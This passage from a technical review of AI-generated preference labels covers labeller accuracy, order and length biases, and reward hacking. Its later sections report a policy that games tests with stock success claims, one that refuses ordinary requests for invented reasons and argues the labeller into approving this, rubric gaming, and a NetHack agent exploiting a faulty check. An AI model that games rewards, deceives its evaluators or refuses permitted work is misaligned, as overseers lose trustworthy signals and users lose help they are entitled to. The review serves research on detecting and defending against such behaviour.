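Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. Labelling nine responses to a prompt cost ¥0.35 instead of ¥0.32, while human labelling of a single pair cost ¥6.3. The method requires a known correct answer for each prompt.

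They also used GPT-4 to find harmful answers from the starting policy, and had the policy rewrite about 1,000 of them as harmless ones. Each original and its rewrite formed a training pair. The lowest rate of toxic answers during training was 0.31%, compared with 0.61% for basic labels and 1.84% before training.

The human evaluation covered only 240 prompts, and the number of satisfactory answers fell by 11 with basic labels and rose by five with mixed labels. Benchmarks give firmer support. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic labels but was unchanged with mixed labels. With longer training, both policies got worse. More accurate labels also didn't always improve the skill being judged, since the share of satisfactory answers in mathematics stayed at 25% throughout.

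Lee and colleagues might have missed a problem like this, because their raters ranked answers and didn't separately check whether each one met the request.

### Starting with easy pairs

Labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, reduced the damage by training the reward model on easy pairs first. They split the prompts equally among four stages:

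1. An answer that the model wrote under instructions to be good, against one it wrote under instructions to be bad.
2. An ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good answer against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary answers.

Only the last stage needs a labeller, in this case Llama 3.3 70B. In the middle stages, the instructions already imply which answer should be better. GPT-4o's labels differed from these assumed labels in 11–15% of pairs when a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and in 1–3% when a 32-billion-parameter model did.

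The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, as the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the base model's.

| Pairs used | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Four stages, shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

Every case used the same number of pairs. The mixture was no better than ordinary pairs when the stages were in the wrong order, and starting with the hard pairs was clearly harmful. Easy-to-hard training also avoided a small loss of general knowledge. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.2% to 66.8% with ordinary pairs but was 68.3% with the four stages. However, the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o, and people might see smaller differences.

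### What developers use now

It's hard to tell where companies still use human labels to train leading commercial models because, as Lambert notes, they don't disclose their mix of human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues recommended keeping trained human experts as the standard in areas such as medicine, law and employment, where a labeller's biases could do serious harm.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same three training stages for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models first imitate demonstrations, then learn from preference pairs through DPO, and finally go through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Preference labels therefore shape the models before reinforcement learning begins, and that last stage can reward a correct result without a person or an AI labeller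 judging which answer is better.

The DPO stage of Olmo 3 used about 260,000 pairs, none of which required a person to compare the answers:

- In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. This is Geng and colleagues' size rule.
- In another 125,000, a GPT model served as the labeller.
- The remaining 10,000 were conversations with several turns, in which the preferred final answer again came from the stronger of two models.

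A better labeller didn't automatically improve the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers first tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as the labeller and updating the models that wrote the answers. The new pairs led to worse results than the previous Olmo's dataset. Because both changes were made together, the labeller may not have been the cause. If the newer models all wrote good answers, the two answers in each pair may have differed too little to teach the model much, as Geng and colleagues' findings would suggest.

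Dropping the labeller didn't remove its biases either. The GPT labeller preferred longer answers, and the size rule had a similar effect because larger models write more. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user believes, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after training with checkable rewards. Training on only the GPT-labelled pairs raised the rate less than training on only the size-rule pairs.

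## How accurate and consistent AI labels are

Researchers check AI labels by comparing them with people's choices, with a ranking known to be correct, or with the labeller's own answers when it judges the same pair again. These checks can give very different results for the same labeller. One that always picks the longer answer gives the same label every time and may often match people's choices, but on a mathematics problem it is right only by chance.

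### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues compared preference labels from three sizes of PaLM 2 with human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The largest model matched the human choice on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. OpenAI, which collected the human choices, had estimated that its raters agreed with one another 73–77% of the time.

The largest labeller's figure is about as high as the human one, but the two cover different pairs. Lee and colleagues tested the labellers only on pairs where the rater had been highly confident, with a mark of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale, while the human figure covers the whole dataset. People probably agree more often on clear-cut pairs, so the largest labeller may do worse than people on the same pairs.

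No labeller can reach 100% on this measure if the raters themselves disagree. Assume that each rater gives the majority's choice with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 75% means that $q$ is about 0.85, so a labeller that always gave the majority's choice would match a single rater only about 85% of the time.

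Results also vary between comparable labellers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents, then used each model's choices to rank the systems by how often their summaries won. For coherence, GPT-4o-mini's ranking put 24 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as human marks did, while the ranking from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small did so for only 15, close to chance. Even the better result is weak evidence about single labels, because each ranking averages over many comparisons.

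### Judging research proposals

People agree much less when the material is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

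Working alone, the researchers ordered pairs the same way as their colleagues only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After the discussion, the choices they felt strongly confident about matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 68% of the time.

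For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only choices made with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points between the scores. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the choice on an estimated 77% of these pairs. This human agreement rate comes from the same filtered pairs as the models' results, unlike the rate for Reddit summaries.

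The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

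Part of the problem was that the models misunderstood the task. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well each one answered it. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so if that estimate is correct, Fable 5 was applying a different standard from the researchers.

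A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the *TASTE* announcement also appeared, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made enough effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers' choices may be a poor guide to which proposal would lead to better research.

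*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a very different result from a test with measured outcomes. One model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, another carries them out, and the results determine the score. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half of the computation (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments isn't the same skill as choosing between proposals, and Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5. Still, the result is a reason not to treat low agreement with researchers' opinions as proof of poor research judgement.

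### Agreement with a known correct order

In simple environments, software can work out which of two states is closer to the goal, so no human opinion is needed. Lin and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs of consecutive states in each of their three grid worlds:

| Labeller | No locked doors | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
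| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The two weaker models did much worse when there were locked doors, probably because an agent may have to move away from the target to fetch a key. The state nearer the target is then not always the better one. GPT-4, now an old model, made almost no mistakes.

The small vision-language models that Müller and Kudenko used in 2026 had more difficulty with images of robots, choosing the better image between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. The better image was the one with the object closer to its goal, according to the simulator's exact positions. The distance from the gripper to the object mattered only if the object was in the same place in both images.

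Some of the mistakes may have been unavoidable, because a fixed camera can hide depth and even a reference computed from exact positions depends on how someone defined progress.

### Order bias

Smaller labellers tend to have a stronger order bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. The direction of the bias also changed with size, so a correction that worked for one model could make another worse. On the pairs where a model picked the same position both times, the largest model picked the first summary 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models picked the second 91% and 99% of the time.

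Consistency is also a limited sign of accuracy, because a model can contradict the human choice in both orders, and swapping the summaries doesn't reveal this. The largest model gave consistent answers on 82% of pairs. On the other 18%, the average of its two answers decided the label. If those labels were at least as good as coin flips, they supplied at least 9 of the 78 percentage points of accuracy. The consistent answers then supplied at most 69 points, so the model contradicted the human choice in both orders on at least 13% of all pairs.

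Recent models still have position bias. In Baig and colleagues' test, reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes also tended to be less accurate, even though the test averaged over both orders. Averaging evens out the effect of position, but if a model chose by position instead of comparing the proposals, it can't show which one is better.

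The most extreme case is Ovis2, the larger of Müller and Kudenko's two models, which favored the second image on four tasks with the same robot arm. In 10,000 comparisons per task, with each image shown first as often as second, it chose the second image 81% of the time for pressing a button, 89% for opening a door, 93% for opening a drawer and 94% for opening a window.

With a bias this strong, overall accuracy can be misleading. For the window, Ovis2 was right in about 5,470 of the 10,000 comparisons, or 55%, which looks little better than guessing. However, when it went against its usual choice and picked the first image, it was right about 90% of the time. The better image came second in 4,950 comparisons, so always choosing the second image would have given 4,950 correct answers. Ovis2 chose the first image 639 times, for a net gain of about 520 correct answers, which means that about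 580 of those choices were right and 60 wrong.

On the drawer task, overall accuracy was 48%, but only about a third of the choices of the first image were correct. By the same calculation, the choices that the order bias can't explain mostly favoured the wrong image, whereas on the window task the bias hid a real ability to recognise progress.

A constant order bias does limited damage to the reward model if the software puts each pair of images in random order. Each image is equally likely to come second, so a preference for the second position favours one image in some comparisons and the other in similar ones. The biased labels pull the two images' scores together without consistently favouring either. Müller and Kudenko suggest this is one reason a loss function designed for noisy labels made no difference in their experiments.

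It may also explain a result from Lee and colleagues. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, but a reward model trained on its labels agreed with them on 66.4% of a separate set. With the largest model, the reward model agreed with people less often than the labels did (74.2% against 78.0%). The comparison is rough because the sets of pairs differ, but many of the smallest model's mistakes seem to have cancelled out in training.

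### Biases that stay with the answer

A preference for longer answers doesn't cancel out in this way. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their lengths, so the bias remains and the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. If a labeller chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model turns that into a score gap of 0.41. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't remove the gap.

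To measure length bias, researchers need to separate length from quality, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. Lee and colleagues did this for their human raters by fitting a curve that predicted each choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then using its prediction for answers of equal length. The same method works for AI labels, but only if the curve captures the effect of length correctly. A more direct test is to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether the labeller then prefers it.

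AI feedback can introduce a length bias even in recent training data, as it did with the GPT labeller for Olmo 3. Li and colleagues' GPT-3.5 labeller had a related bias towards detail.

Gupta and Kumar also list self-preference, the tendency to favour text that the labeller wrote or text much like it, among the known biases of AI labellers. It too is hard to measure, because a strong model's own answers may be the best ones. A researcher has to show that the model favours its own answers more often than people do, or more often than known correct answers justify.

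The harm caused by a labeller favouring its own writing depends on who wrote the answers. In ordinary RLAIF, the same policy writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for that policy's writing gives neither an advantage. The labeller may still favour whichever answer is closer to its own style. In Baig and colleagues' test, Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so favouring its own work gave it no reason to choose one over another.

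Self-preference matters more when a pair contains answers from different models, or when an AI labeller evaluates the finished policies. For example, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge policies trained to imitate GPT-4's answers. A preference for its own style could have raised those policies' win rates and made training on demonstrations look more effective than it was.

### What repetition repairs

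A simple way to deal with unreliable answers is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a labeller is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority becomes steadily more accurate:

| Answers per pair | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, a labeller could always be right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy would also be 60%, but repeating the question would not improve it.

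Asking the labeller several times and taking the majority answer can even make the labels worse, because voting reinforces the answer it usually gives for a pair, whether right or wrong. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, where a bias favours the wrong answer. A single answer is right 60% of the time on average. With nine answers, the majority is right on nearly every pair in the first half but on only 10% of those in the second, so average accuracy drops to 55%.

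Lin and colleagues tested repeated labeling in the grid world with two locked doors. They took correct labels and added random errors until a chosen share, from 60% to 90%, was still correct. They made one to ten such copies to simulate that many answers for each pair. They fitted scores to the labels and trained three policies for each setting, using the change in score as the reward.

Collecting repeated answers for each pair helped at every level of accuracy. When labels were only 60% accurate, policies learned nothing from one answer per pair but became almost optimal with ten. This is because a single answer is wrong 40% of the time, while with ten independent answers the wrong state gets more votes on only 17% of pairs. The correct state gets more votes on 63%, and the votes tie on 20%. Ties do little harm here because conflicting labels bring the two states' scores closer together,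 which shrinks the reward for moving between them towards zero.

However, Lin and colleagues created the errors by reversing labels at random, independently for each copy. The table includes this case, in which repetition is certain to help. The experiment shows what score changes can do when mistakes are independent, but it doesn't show that a language model makes such mistakes.

They also ran a test with a real labeller, Mixtral, which had given the least consistent answers. On four tasks, they asked it about each pair five times and trained five policies per method. Policies learned faster and earned higher rewards when score changes were based on five answers rather than one, with the largest improvement in the grid world with one locked door. At least some of Mixtral's mistakes must therefore have varied from one answer to the next. But they could have used the same number of queries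 to label five times as many different pairs, which also helps random mistakes cancel out.

Asking a labeller about each pair twice is a quick way to check whether its mistakes are independent. A labeller that is right 60% of the time with independent mistakes should repeat its answer only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A labeller that is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% on the other half has the same overall accuracy, but would repeat its answer 70% of the time. If repeated answers agree much more often than independence predicts, more votes will help little. The check requires an estimate of the labeller's accuracy, and therefore a set of pairs with trusted answers.

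A mixed panel of labellers could help if its members made different mistakes. But if they all favour long answers, their votes share that bias, as repeated answers from one model do.

### Estimating the reliability of a single label

Asking every question many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers also try to identify the labels most likely to be wrong, which they can then discard or give less weight. Tu and colleagues, for instance, discarded every pair whose answer depended on the order of the two responses.

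Whether discarding the pairs that fail such a test is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate the remaining labels are. Lee and colleagues' smallest labeller was 62.7% accurate overall, and only 44% of its pairs would pass. If its labels on the failing pairs were right half the time, its labels on the passing pairs would be about 79% accurate. If the failing labels were right 60% of the time, accuracy on the passing pairs would be only about 66%, and discarding more than half of the data would achieve little.

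Giving a pair less weight keeps it in the training set. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L = -u \log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected items, and $u$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Unlike a soft label of 0.6, which trains the two scores towards a fixed gap, a hard label with a weight of 0.6 still pushes them apart without limit, only less strongly. The weight matters when labels conflict. If one label favours A with a weight of 0.8 and another favours B with a weight of 0.4, the pushes balance when the model gives A a 67% chance of winning.

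The difficulty is choosing the weights. Gupta and Kumar tried to estimate how far each judgement could be trusted using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns one predicted value into a set of plausible values. They applied it to marks from 1 to 5:

1. Collect summaries that have both a human mark and a mark from the labeller, and calculate the difference between the two marks for each summary.
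2. Find a threshold $\hat q$ that is large enough to cover 90% of these differences, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
3. For a new summary, list every mark within $\hat q$ of the labeller's mark.

If the new summaries resemble the old ones, the list contains the human mark at least 90% of the time on average. This held in the tests for all four labellers and all four criteria. A shorter list is meant to indicate a more reliable label. The list contained an average of about three marks for relevance and about 3.9 for coherence. For fluency and factual consistency, it contained nearly all five marks, so the guarantee gave almost no information about the summary's quality.

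Across all the results, longer lists tended to go with larger errors (rank correlation 0.58). Most of this correlation comes from differences between criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and about zero for relevance. The method is therefore much better at identifying criteria that labellers judge badly than individual bad labels.

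This weakness comes from the formula. For a given labeller and criterion, calibration produces a single threshold for every summary. If $\hat q = 1$, a mark of 3 gives the list 2, 3, 4, while a mark of 5 gives 4, 5, which is shorter only because the scale ends at 5. Gupta and Kumar recommend accepting judgements with at most two marks on the list, but with this threshold the rule would accept every 1 and every 5. A useful estimate for single labels would need a threshold that changes with the summary, for example according to how much the labeller's answers vary.

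Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use conformal prediction in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, but they assess the answers in a pair instead of the label. They argue that a comparison between two unreliable answers provides little information, even if the labeller is sure which one is better. If the model's token probabilities are available, they treat an answer as more reliable when the model was more likely to write it. Otherwise, they sample several answers and check how often the same or a similar one comes up. They then sort the answers into two sets with different levels of coverage, each with its own weight. A pair gets the weight of the set its answers are in, or the average of the two weights if they are in different sets.

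Chen and colleagues trained three open models on three datasets, both with a reward model and with DPO. The weights improved the average score in all 18 cases, by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100. The consistent gains are encouraging, but they are small and no larger than those from methods that estimate the reliability of the label itself.

These weights can also be high for a pair whose label is wrong, because a model can be very likely to write two answers that a biased labeller then puts in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored the trained models, so a bias it shared with the training labels could have looked like an improvement.

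## How policies exploit an AI labeller

Researchers usually measure a labeller's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. But during training, the policy writes more of whatever earns a high reward, including answers that the labeller wrongly accepts. Gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a policy solves 30% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Once in 1,000 answers, it writes a stock phrase claiming success instead of attempting the problem. The labeller judges every genuine attempt correctly but accepts the stock phrase 90% of the time, so at first it mislabels fewer than one answer in 1,000.

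Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The phrase earns 0.9 on average and a genuine attempt earns 0.3, so the odds of the phrase against a genuine attempt triple every round.

| Round | Stock phrases | Answers the labeller accepts | Answers that are correct | Labeller's accuracy |
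|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 7% | 34% | 28% | 93% |
| 6 | 42% | 55% | 17% | 62% |
| 8 | 87% | 82% | 4% | 22% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 0.5% | 11% |

The labeller hasn't changed. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The example assumes that the policy gets no better at mathematics. If it improved, genuine attempts would get more reward and the phrase would spread more slowly.

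### Which mistakes a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which loopholes a policy would find. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that labellers are known to accept on mathematics problems. For each kind, they measured how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the labeller accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step to get the kind's exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step.

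Suppose the labeller accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time. That kind of answer has an exposure of about 0.7. A second kind, which the labeller accepts 60% of the time and the policy writes 2% of the time, has an exposure of about 3.1, so the policy will probably exploit the second kind first.

Policies came to exploit the labeller in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A labeller's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a labeller with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

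All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight answers to the same problem. If the labeller accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer gets a boost of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

which is about 1.9 when $q$ is 0.2 and 0.7 when $q$ is 0.65. A trick that works is therefore worth much more where honest attempts usually fail.

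In these experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy hardly ever wrote the worthless answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to write them occasionally. Without this initial training, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. A larger policy or a longer run might also find flaws that nobody has listed.

A labeller can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a labeller that was calibrated on answers from four other models and then left unchanged. Across 25,600 answers from the policy during training, the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and its calibration error was about half that of an ordinary labeller built on the same model (0.074 against 0.141). One of Lyu and colleagues' runs used three times as many answers, so it's less clear whether the labeller would stay accurate over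 longer training.

### Labellers that reason before they judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a labeller harder to exploit. They trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with the small Qwen3 labellers that had learned from gpt-oss-120b. That larger model, the reference labeller, then gave the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts marks from 0 to 9, which the researchers treated as correct.

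Some of the small labellers gave a mark immediately. Every policy trained with one of these eventually hacked it, earning nearly the top mark from it while the reference labeller's marks fell. Larger labellers delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

Other small labellers first learned to reproduce the reference labeller's written reasoning. With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the reference labeller's marks kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

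| Small labeller | Agreement with the reference labeller | Did the reference labeller rate the policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

A labeller's agreement with the reference labeller on a fixed test didn't predict whether its policies would earn high marks. The 4-billion-parameter labeller with imitated reasoning agreed with the reference less often than either 14-billion-parameter labeller, yet only its policies earned high marks.

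Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers and found that a policy built from Llama 3.1 8B had learned to deceive the reference labeller. It declined ordinary requests for made-up reasons and added text to persuade the labeller that declining was right. They found this strategy consistently across more than 100 answers. The labelling prompt already included an instruction to give very low marks to answers crafted to win high ones, and more specific warnings didn't help.

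The same policy did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model. It scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a labeller that compared answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It also relied on deception, partly by inventing requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's.

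So the reasoning labellers were better only by the standard of a reference labeller that could itself be fooled. They probably copied its blind spots along with its reasoning, so the policy was trained against a close copy of it. The policies built from two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model. Newer labellers might catch the deception.

### Exploiting a checklist

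Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for a labeller's preferences, but policies exploit them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak labeller (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for and calculated the share that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

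With the weak labeller, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong labeller, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak labeller peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong labeller was still improving at the end of training.

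Both labellers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted answers that addressed the right topic without making the right claim.

Some of the hacking exploited gaps in the rubrics rather than mistakes by the labeller. The panel members preferred the medical policy trained with the strong labeller to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. The policy's answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The evidence linking these changes to the rubrics' balance is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues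 didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

### The oracle in NetHack

A policy can also use good labels to exploit a different reward. Klissarov and colleagues trained NetHack agents on both AI labels and a task reward for finding the Oracle. The agents that earned the task reward almost never left the first level, even though the Oracle lives deep in the dungeon.

The agents had found another way to pass the test, because the software checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. An agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters from the game. The agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination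 lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

The loophole was in the task's reward, but an agent trained on that reward alone never found it, because it didn't survive long enough or learn the necessary skills. Training on the AI labels developed those skills, but an agent trained only on the labels had no reason to look for the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour on their own produce unwanted behaviour when combined.

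When the labelling prompt was reworded with almost the same meaning, agents trained on the new labels stopped using the hallucination trick and went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. In the ordinary game, where the goal is a high score, the same rewording made no significant difference. It would have been hard to predict from the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

Klissarov and colleagues also fixed the test so that success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still find the Oracle, though less often. More accurate labels would not have closed the loophole. Potential-based shaping would not have closed it either, because it preserves whatever policy is best for the task's reward, including one that exploits a faulty test.

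### Policies that label their own answers

In a self-labelling loop, a model writes answers, labels them, trains on the labels and starts again. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. They then ran two rounds of the following:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each.
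3. The policy marks each answer out of 5 three times, and the software averages the marks.
4. The policy trains with DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest marks.

The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The policy also became a slightly better labeller, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. In a blind check on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred later versions over a baseline model by a wider margin than earlier versions.

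But the answers became 2.3 times as long, which may explain part of the higher win rate. Performance in mathematics improved little. Scores fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual ones. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking.

Later experiments suggest that the gains run out quickly. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model that labelled its own answers fell from 21.8% after two rounds to 16.9% after three. The paper suggests this happened because every round used the same prompts. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the corrected win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0% over several rounds, and suggests that length bias can make self-labelling look more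 successful than it is.

A model that trains on its own labels has no outside source of correction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training a model only to be consistent with itself allows trivial solutions, so the model should also train on correct data or rewards. For instance, a model could agree with itself perfectly by writing worthless answers and giving them all the top score.

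*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added two controls to the loop. The first limits the length of answers. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst scores 2.0. With a tolerance of 10% of that range, every answer above 4.52 counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The longest answer near the bottom of the range becomes the rejected one. The second control trains the model as a labeller by having it compare pairs of its own judgements and learn from the better ones.

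Over four rounds, the corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed about the same length. It reached 35.5% with the length limit alone, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the second control. The comparisons of judgements had a length bias of their own, which required another filter. GPT-4 judged the final answers here too, so these win rates don't rule out that the model exploited a weakness AI labellers share.

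### How well the defences work

New labels help when a reward model is out of date, as in the Pong experiment of Christiano and colleagues, but not when the labeller itself is wrong. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, the labellers judged every new answer during training, and the policies still exploited them.

There is little evidence that penalising drift from the starting model stops a policy from exploiting the labeller. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four strengths of the penalty with their 14-billion-parameter labeller, and the policy hacked the labeller in every case. A calculation using the penalty from the background section suggests why. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 times, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.69 of a mark, so a trick that gains a whole mark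 still raises the policy's total reward. A much larger $\beta$ would prevent this, but it would also hold back useful changes.

Blocking a known trick stops a policy from using it, but the policy may find another. The policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which predicts how a software environment will respond, learned to raise its scores by praising its own predictions. Its developers stopped giving credit for praise in the parts of a prediction that have a single right answer, and hid the policy's reasoning from the labeller. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick a policy exploited, it began exploiting a different one 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

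The evidence for using a stronger labeller is more direct than the evidence for using several. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak labeller wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one. Their panel of labellers was used only to check the results, not in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists groups of reward models among the common defences, along with randomly dropping some of a rubric's criteria at each step. More labellers may not be enough, since the deceptive answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1.

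Outside labellers are still useful for deciding when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends having a stronger labeller from another model family mark the policy's answers every 20 steps and watching for a growing gap between its marks and the training labeller's. To test such warning systems, Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a labeller so they can see when hacking begins (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

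Human checks must cover new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a labeller whose developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with people on 80% of a small sample. On the full set, it agreed on only 52%. The checks also have to continue during training, since the policy's answers keep changing.

People don't need to read many answers to catch a trick that a policy uses often. If the trick appears in 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 will include at least one example about 95% of the time. Reading the answers exposed the deceptive Llama policy, and watching the games exposed the hallucinating agent, although both had good scores. Answers that are just longer, more confident and slightly less accurate are harder to notice, because people often prefer them too.

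## Preference cycles, which no single score can represent

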